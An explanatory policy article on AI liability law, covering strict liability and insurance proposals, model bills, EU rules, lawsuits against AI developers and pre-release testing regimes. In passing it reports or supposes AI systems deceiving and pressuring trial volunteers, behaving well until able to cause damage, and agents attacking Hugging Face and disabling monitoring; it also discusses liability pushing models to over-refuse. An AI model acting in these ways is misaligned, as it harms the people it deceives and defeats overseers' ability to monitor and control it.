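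The largest developers could pay $10 billion in damages, but some possible disasters would cost far more. Ramakrishnan imagines a company worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would do $1 trillion of damage with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Either disaster would bankrupt the company, so strict liability gives it no financial reason to choose the safer release.

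### Weil's remedies

Weil agrees that ordinary damages can't deter a harm too large for anyone to pay. He would charge developers when they narrowly avoid one. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it tricks or pressures people into taking a risky drug. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, which Weil would divide among the victims as punitive damages of $20 million each.

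American law makes such an award difficult. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil's award is 200 times the ordinary damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. A legislature could change the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it would have less freedom to allow higher ratios. Somebody would also have to estimate the 0.2% figure. Weil replies that a regulator would have to make a similar estimate earlier, without having seen how the system failed.

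His plan also depends on near misses being common. If there are 1,000 for every $1 trillion catastrophe, awards of $1 billion each would cover the risk, but with only ten, each award would have to be $100 billion, which few companies could pay. A system clever enough to behave well until it could do serious damage might cause no near misses.

Weil's other remedy is compulsory insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Suppose the firm that can pay only $1 billion must insure itself against the full $10 billion. The insurer expects to pay out $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it. If the insurer can check that the firm has taken the precaution, it can lower the premium by about $50 million, which gives the firm a reason to spend the $10 million that the precaution costs. The firm would never buy this cover voluntarily, because the premium would be at least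 $50 million and its own expected loss without insurance is $10 million or less.

Under Weil's scheme, a developer could not deploy the model unless it could afford an insurance policy or show that it had enough money of its own. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, also caution that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, since a company that will never have to pay for harm has nothing to insure against.

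### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Insurance can also make people careless, since the insurer will pay for the harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite this. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a reason to favour regulation by insurance, but he gives examples on both sides. Some insurers have audited their customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information.

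Trout concludes that insurance could be most useful for preventing catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers already punish companies for many smaller failures. He doesn't expect the market to produce this insurance by itself, so he recommends a law that requires cover for catastrophic risks only and encourages the leading developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which they would own together. Members of a mutual pay for one another's disasters, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. A single insurer also has no competitors to undercut. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, because the developer would then be inspecting itself.

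Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of business policy. Insurers worry that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas they normally rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year.

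These exclusions mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI. A specialised insurer might still be able to price the risks of a few frontier developers, but the exclusions make it unlikely that existing insurers will volunteer to cover them.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July, the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the Statement on Superintelligence, published its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The act is a draft strict liability law for state legislatures to adopt.

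| Section | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| 1. Title | Names the act |
| 2. Findings and purpose | Reasonable care can't eliminate the danger, and developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms |
| 3. Definitions | Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion in property damage. A frontier developer has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run and controls a general model capable of such harm |
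| 4. Legal status of AI | An AI model is not a legal person, and a developer can't defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly |
| 5. Strict liability | Frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm regardless of fault. Those that release a model's weights answer for foreseeable harm for five years |
| 6. Exemptions | Users, universities, cloud providers and independent companies that build on the model are not liable under the act |
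| 7. Enforcement | Victims can sue alone or as a group within six years of discovering the injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties, usually up to $5 million per violation. Contracts can't waive these rights or shift the developer's liability to others |
| 8. Other law | Negligence, product liability and other claims remain available |
| 9. Effective date | The act takes effect 90 days after enactment, and the rest survives if a court strikes down one part |

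If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the whole loss from any of them, much as the Wisconsin owner could from the railway. The developers would then split the damages according to how much each contributed to the harm. Section 4 resembles a California law, AB 316, which already stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a complete excuse.

The institute drops the need to prove fault mainly because the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. Victims of smaller accidents face the same difficulty, but the act does not help them. If nine patients died after a company's AI agents shut down their hospital's computers, their families could use the act only if a court counted the shutdown as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Separate accidents can together meet the act's thresholds, however, so a developer whose models caused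 100 unconnected deaths within twelve months would be strictly liable for them.

A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would help with smaller harms. It would define frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A court would consider whether people could realistically have stopped the model in time, how well the developer secured it, and how thorough and independent the developer's testing was. Developers would have to keep their test results and logs for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

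The strict liability act has neither an insurance requirement nor punitive damages for near misses, so a firm that can pay only $1 billion would still skip the $10 million precaution. The act also imposes strict liability only for the largest harms. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability works worst for these because they are the most likely to bankrupt a developer. In 2024, Weil criticised Anthropic for proposing that developers pay only after an actual catastrophe. His criticism also applies to the act, although the institute's rule is much stricter about who pays.

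### How liability can make things worse

Ramakrishnan's most serious objection is that any form of liability may discourage a self-interested company from investigating dangers or disclosing what it finds. The company's test results can help a claimant prove that its model caused the harm. They can also show that the company knew about the danger, which may justify punitive damages. This is a familiar problem with toxic chemicals, but Ramakrishnan thinks it is worse with AI because the companies hold so much of the knowledge about its dangers.

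The same incentive to make harm harder to trace can affect how a developer releases a model. If people use the model through the company's own servers, its logs may show who carried out a cyberattack and how. If the company publishes the weights, victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Negligence rules partly counter this incentive, because a jury may find the riskier release careless. Strict liability doesn't, because choosing the safer release gives the developer no defense in court.

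Liability can also encourage recklessness after a disaster. A developer that learns it will probably owe more than it is worth might rush out a more powerful and more dangerous model in the hope of earning enough to survive. It has little to lose, because it would probably go bankrupt anyway. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

Weil's best answer to the first problem is compulsory insurance. A developer that refuses to test its model will have trouble persuading an insurer to cover it, so it has to produce evidence before anyone gets hurt. Insurance could also reduce the temptation to gamble, because the insurer would pay the claims and the company could survive. But the punitive damages he proposes would make the first problem worse. In the clinical-trial example, a developer that noticed the deception before the victims did would have a $2 billion incentive to keep quiet.

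Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for harm, disclose it or hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired investigators could be personally liable. He doubts this would be enough, and also wants the law to require developers to investigate risks and let independent experts check their work. Weil admits that compulsory insurance is partly a form of regulation before harm occurs. Both therefore want an outsider to examine a dangerous model before its release, but they disagree about whether that outsider should answer to an insurer's shareholders or to the public.

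They also disagree about how to account for AI's benefits. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm himself, it may make the model refuse too often, because it doesn't earn the full value of the model's good advice. Weil would use subsidies to reward such benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision about the medicine, since the developer would receive the money either way. He is right about that case, but his argument is weaker for a model that can design a virus, because few people would mind an extra refusal there.

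Weil (2024) argues in *The Limits of Liability* that liability can't address every AI risk. If Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then rushes and causes an accident, nobody could plausibly sue Meta. Weil adds that the threat of damages would do little to restrain AI laboratories if governments took them over, because officials respond more to politics than to money.

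### Europe's new product liability law

American courts have not settled whether software is a product, but the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as one. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers don't supply it commercially.

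A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove fault. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that her claim is probably right. These rules address much of the Future of Life Institute's complaint about hidden evidence, and they apply regardless of how many people were injured.

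The directive allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of personal data. In the hospital example, the patients' families could sue, but the hospital couldn't recover its own costs. If the agents came from a model that the developer used only internally, the families might not be able to use the directive either, because the developer had not put the model on the market.

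A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The defence could help AI developers, because their models often behave in ways they didn't expect. But it depends on the most advanced knowledge available, so a company can't use it just by showing that it didn't know about the defect.

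A second law would have helped with claims that the directive doesn't cover. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for people suing under national rules about fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. A business that loses money because of someone else's AI must still rely on the law of the country where it sues.

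### Bills that would limit liability

Some American legislators want to limit developers' liability. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February, would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could instead accept the EU's safety requirements or make a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

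According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and $1 billion in property damage. The Future of Life Institute would make developers pay for nearly the same disasters, even if they were not at fault.

A federal bill, the RISE Act, would have protected developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers made mistakes using their AI. Senator Cynthia Lummis, who introduced it in June 2025, argued that trained professionals should remain responsible for their own advice. Developers would have had to publish details of how their models worked, and would still have been liable for recklessness. The AI researcher Andrew Ng similarly argues that liability should fall on particular applications rather than on the general models behind them. This is reasonable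 when a hospital misuses a sound model, but much less so when the model itself is faulty, because the hospital can't retrain it.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that liability rules that differ between states would hold back innovation and hurt small developers most, and that state judges lack the expertise to apply them consistently. Weil answers that strict liability has no list of requirements to vary between states, since a company just pays for the harm it causes. That is true if every state adopts strict liability, but otherwise a company could face it in Rhode Island and have immunity in Illinois.

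Vaccines are the best precedent for protecting manufacturers from liability. Lawsuits drove several American producers out of the market, and Ramakrishnan cites evidence that research and production recovered after Congress limited producers' liability in 1986. But Congress also created a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, to compensate people injured by them. It likewise required nuclear power companies to carry insurance when it capped their liability in 1957. The Illinois bill would give developers legal protection in exchange for publishing documents, which would not compensate anyone who was harmed.

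The protection would also remove the incentive in the $10 million example. A developer that carelessly skipped the precaution would owe nothing for the $10 billion harm unless a claimant could prove recklessness, which usually means the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it. An engineer's memo recommending the precaution could provide that proof, so the company would have a reason to discourage such memos.

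## What lawsuits against AI developers have achieved

Gabriel Weil expects developers to take more care if they have to pay for harm. By December 2026, families, authors and state governments had brought dozens of suits that begin to test whether he is right. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for copying pirated books, and the chatbot company Character.AI settled five cases over harm to young people on secret terms. But none of the main suits over a death has reached a verdict, and it is hard to show that any of the dozens of suits made AI safer.

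| Case | Alleged harm | Main legal claims | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A 14-year-old's suicide | Negligence, product liability | Settled in January |
| Raine v. OpenAI and 32 coordinated cases | Suicides, psychosis, a killing | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Pending in San Francisco |
| Tumbler Ridge cases against OpenAI | Eight killings | Negligence, product liability | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
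| Bartz v. Anthropic | Copying of pirated books | Copyright | Judge approved the settlement in July; appeals filed |
| Florida, Texas and eight other states v. OpenAI | Misleading users, endangering children | Mostly consumer protection | Pending |
| California v. OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face | Public nuisance, unfair business practices | Filed on 16 November |

### Whether a chatbot is a product

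Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company's bots imitate real and fictional people. According to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026), Garcia alleged that her son had formed a deep relationship with the bots and withdrawn from his family, and that the company did not respond adequately when he mentioned harming himself. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired the founders.

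Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case. Its lawyers, quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, compared it to failed suits over music, films and video games. They argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims, and that product liability doesn't apply to services or ideas.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for complaints about ideas the bots expressed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the bots' output was speech. She also kept Google in the case as a possible component manufacturer, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped build its models into the app (Winston & Strawn, 2025).

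Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she found the chatbot to be a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written by defence lawyers, says she left the question open. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents claimants, says the ruling found that chatbot output isn't protected speech, but Conway didn't go that far. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway decided only that Garcia could try to prove hers.

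The defendants settled with Garcia in January 2026, so she never had to prove her claims at trial. Lawyers can still quote Judge Conway's reasoning, but a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges.

### The ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide at 16, alleging that ChatGPT had given him detailed instructions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also alleged OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The second allegation could matter a great deal if the case reaches a jury, because claimants often have to show that a safer design was available.

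OpenAI answered that November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told it that he had suicidal thoughts years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, since its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about suicide.

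San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman now handles the Raine case and 32 others. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes one of the newest, over the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father alleges that the boy asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, as Character.AI argued about its own chatbots. The question was still open at the start of December.

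Some of the families also rely on a California law against deliberately aiding a suicide. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the first eight cases included this claim. It is easier to prove that a company was careless if it broke a safety law. But the families would have to show that the encouragement was deliberate, and it is unclear whose intention would count when a model produced the words.

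Another of the coordinated cases was brought by the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT, which Adams may never have used, fed her son's delusions. Soelberg's estate has brought a separate federal suit. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss that suit as a duplicate. The judge reasoned that a chatbot might encourage self-harm without encouraging violence towards others, or the reverse. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

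### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged the killer's account for conversations about gun violence, and the company closed it in June 2025 without telling the police. Relatives, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 suits. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

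The claimants alleged in September that OpenAI's public relations executives had overruled the safety team. OpenAI disputes this and says the account did not meet its threshold for referring it to the police (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

In November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, but OpenAI argues that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. It also points out that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. On 17 December the judge will hear a separate request to move the litigation to British Columbia.

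The claimants' best evidence exists because OpenAI was monitoring its users. A company that did not monitor its users would have no flagged account for claimants to cite, which is the problem Ramakrishnan warned about. A court could reduce this problem by holding that a company must take reasonable care both to look for threats and to act on those it finds.

### What stands in a claimant's way

Chat logs give the families unusually good evidence of what the model wrote, but not of what the user would have done if the model had written something else. The logs may also record the user's earlier suicidal thoughts and the chatbot's repeated advice to call a helpline. A jury that finds the chatbot contributed to a death can still assign part of the blame to the user. If the jury put the loss at $10 million and the user's share at 40%, a California family would receive $6 million.

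Terms of service are a weaker defence in these cases, because a minor can usually cancel a contract and the victims in Tumbler Ridge never agreed to any terms. Warnings helped OpenAI more in a defamation case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. He lost in a Georgia court in May 2025, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist who received the accusation didn't believe it.

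Section 230, the US law that protects online platforms from liability for their users' content, may not help chatbot companies much, because the model writes the replies. National Law Review considers the law highly unlikely to protect them, but the courts have not settled the question. Families also avoid Section 230 by suing over a chatbot's design, such as its tendency to flatter users or remember too much about them.

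People who survive the harm and sue may also have to show a physical injury. An article by defence lawyers on Mondaq cites a New York case in which a judge dismissed claims over gambling addiction because state law required one. Someone who spent months in a delusion that a chatbot encouraged could face the same objection.

Social media companies have already lost jury trials over the design of their products. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman known as K.G.M., who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. The judge had rejected Meta's attempt to end her case under Section 230. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety.

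The Los Angeles verdict matters for AI because the judge had dismissed the product liability claims years earlier, leaving the negligence claims. OpenAI could therefore persuade a court that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product and still be found negligent. The free-speech defence is harder to avoid in chatbot cases, though, because people mostly blame a chatbot for its words, whereas an endless social media feed is a design feature whatever the posts say.

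### Anthropic's pirated books

The largest payment came from a copyright lawsuit, not one about safety. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for downloading millions of pirated books to train its Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was legal, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The company settled that September, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls it the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement suit and notes that several people have appealed.

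Damages in this case were far easier to estimate than damages for a death, because copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim between $750 and $150,000 for each wilful infringement without proving any loss. The settlement covered about 480,000 books, so Anthropic faced theoretical damages of $360 million to $72 billion. It paid roughly $3,000 a book. Bereaved families have no such set range to rely on and must prove both the cause and the size of their loss.

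Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement set no precedent on training. The rest of the industry dreads such a precedent, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. The New York Times and other publishers are still suing OpenAI, and in September the US government filed a statement of its views on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying. The publishers asked the judge to give the statement little weight, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows these cases. A federal appeals court has ruled against a defunct legal research company that used AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court specified it was not deciding a case about generative AI.

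### How much the payments hurt

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equaled nearly four months of revenue at the company's rate shortly before it settled, just over $5 billion a year. By February 2026 that rate had reached $14 billion a year, and the same sum equaled less than six weeks of revenue. Meta's $4.2 million share of the K.G.M. award equals about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue, and the New Mexico penalty equals about 16 hours. Thousands of similar claims against Meta are pending, so the total could still become serious. Character.AI's settlements can't be compared this way because their terms are secret.

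Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mainly on computing and staff, so it might well have failed without the lawsuits. It listed assets of $50 million to $100 million, which makes it nearly judgment-proof. Later claimants may have to share what is left, unless they can also hold Google responsible.

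### Whether the companies changed

Character.AI provides the best evidence that lawsuits can make a company safer. In the autumn of 2025, a year after Garcia sued and a few months after Conway's ruling, the company said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its bots. This was a sacrifice, because many of its users were young. But the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason, since the Federal Trade Commission had just begun an inquiry into companion chatbots and legislators were writing laws about them.

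Character.AI's restrictions may not last either. Forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that they were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). A court order could have bound the company more firmly than its promise did.

The evidence that lawsuits led to safeguards is weaker for OpenAI. It published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued, too soon for the filing alone to have caused all that work, although the company may have known a suit was coming. Three weeks earlier, it had introduced reminders to take breaks. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* attributes later changes to the suit, including a ban on ChatGPT discussing suicide with minors, but also reports that OpenAI relaxed some mental health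 restrictions a month later. The company has since added age prediction and parental controls, while facing pressure from legislators and journalists as well as families.

Other changes came before the suits. OpenAI told the Canadian government in February 2026 that it had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police, weeks before the Tumbler Ridge families sued. Anthropic had begun buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued. Both companies may have been trying to avoid liability, as Weil would expect, but they may also have been responding to public anger or doing what they thought was right. Internal emails could help show why they acted, but settlements usually keep them out of public view.

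### The states' suits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *Florida files 1st-in-nation state-led lawsuit against ChatGPT* (Ergocun, 2026) reports that state prosecutors had also opened a criminal investigation after reading a gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight more states each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design put children and vulnerable people at risk. A state that can prove a company misled consumers doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death.

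Texas followed nine days later with much larger demands. It wants $10,000 for each violation, so 100,000 violations would total $1 billion. Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification* reports that Texas also wants to hold Altman personally liable and to bar new OpenAI models from the state until an independent evaluator approves them. That would amount to a judge imposing a licensing system on one company. OpenAI replied that any rules should cover the whole industry.

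Of these cases, California's suit of 16 November comes closest to the dangers that worry Yudkowsky or Amodei. It concerns the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

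Bonta relies partly on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that endangers a whole community. It suits the case because a product liability claim would be difficult when nobody was hurt and OpenAI had not sold the models. California's cities and counties used the doctrine to obtain $305 million from paint companies over lead in people's homes. Oklahoma's supreme court rejected it in 2021 in the state's suit against an opioid manufacturer, so other states may not be able to copy California even if Bonta wins.

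OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the state had singled out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be a reason to investigate the others, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. The spokesperson also cited the detailed reports OpenAI had published since the attack. Attorney General Bonta also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, including one that its agents had disabled monitoring.

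Even a victory for California would not show how courts would handle a catastrophe, because the judge would not have to set damages for thousands of deaths, divide the blame among several developers, or collect more money than a company has. Slower harms would be even harder to bring to court. If AI weakened people's skills or put millions out of work, no single person could easily show which model caused the loss, and much of the conduct behind it might be legal.

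## Rules that apply before harm occurs

A court can make a developer pay a bereaved family, but no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people. If superintelligence killed everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Many people therefore want governments to make developers take precautions before anything goes wrong.

Developers also learn about dangers long before anyone else does. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that a company's own staff will probably be the first to use its most capable models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get. Suppose a laboratory finds in March that a model it plans to release in September can help design a virus. A regulator that hears about this in March can send in outside testers six months earlier than one that sees only released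 products.

Rules written before a danger is understood can miss it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. The company feared that a detailed law would create pointless paperwork and overlook the worst risks, so it backed laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Legislators could then use this information to write more precise rules later. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws of this kind.

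### Three laws

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce the risks they find. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and amended in 2026, mostly require companies to publish a safety plan and follow it.

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53, as signed | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
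|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for models presumed to pose "systemic risk" (over 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute) | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million a year | Developers above the same two thresholds |
| Main duties | Document the model, summarise its training data and adopt a copyright policy. For systemic-risk models, also test, reduce risks and maintain security | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Similar to California's, with a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator |
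| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay". A voluntary code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |
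| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Enforcement so far | The Commission had no power to fine these companies until August | A watchdog complained about OpenAI in February 2026 | None, because the law is not yet in force |

For a large company, the EU's maximum fine is much higher than California's maximum for one violation. At Anthropic's revenue in February 2026, about $14 billion a year, the EU's maximum would be $420 million, or 11 days of revenue. California's would be less than 40 minutes of revenue, although a company can commit several violations.

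SB 53 also lets each company decide what its plan contains. The bill prescribes no particular standards, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But once a company has published its plan, breaking it is illegal.

The February 2026 complaint relied on that duty. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own framework. OpenAI said it had complied. According to Fortune (2026), the group replied that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny whether it was investigating.

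A law like SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less. Zvi observes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the law and keeps a separate safety policy, which he regards as the real one. Keeping them separate is probably legally prudent, but it means that California can mainly enforce the framework.

### The White House Accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It asks each company for four layers of checks:

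1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

The companies have since accepted dates for some of these measures. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they would introduce the controls. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. By the same date they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

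The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can fine a company that misses these dates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own examiner. Some powerful guests at the White House that day, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, did not sign.

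Still, a company that publicly claimed to comply and then missed a deadline might face a claim that it had misled the public, like those several states have brought against OpenAI. The Accord also suggests that its measures could eventually become law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a federal task force that is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February.

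### Testing and blocking

By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. He proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. A qualified outsider would test every model above a threshold of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it.

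The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. Amodei would let officials block a model only because of the four dangers, and he wants safeguards against political favouritism. Without them, a president could hold up a model because its maker had criticised him.

Aviation also shows the risk of relying on private testers. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. If an AI developer chooses and pays its tester, the tester might be similarly reluctant to fail the developer's model.

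The June plan had another gap, which OpenAI's agents exposed in July when they attacked Hugging Face. Most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so a power to block releases would have made no difference. Amodei's principles for legislation, published on 30 November, cover what happens inside the laboratory too. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out all five:

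- Developers would assess the risks when they begin training a frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or an approved third party would test and audit models. Officials could stop a release, a training run or internal use, under clear procedures.
- Independent evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees.
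- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency could extend the wait.
- Models that reached certain levels of ability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or officials could stop their training or deployment.

He would keep liability as well, so a company that obeyed every rule could still have to pay for harm it carelessly caused.

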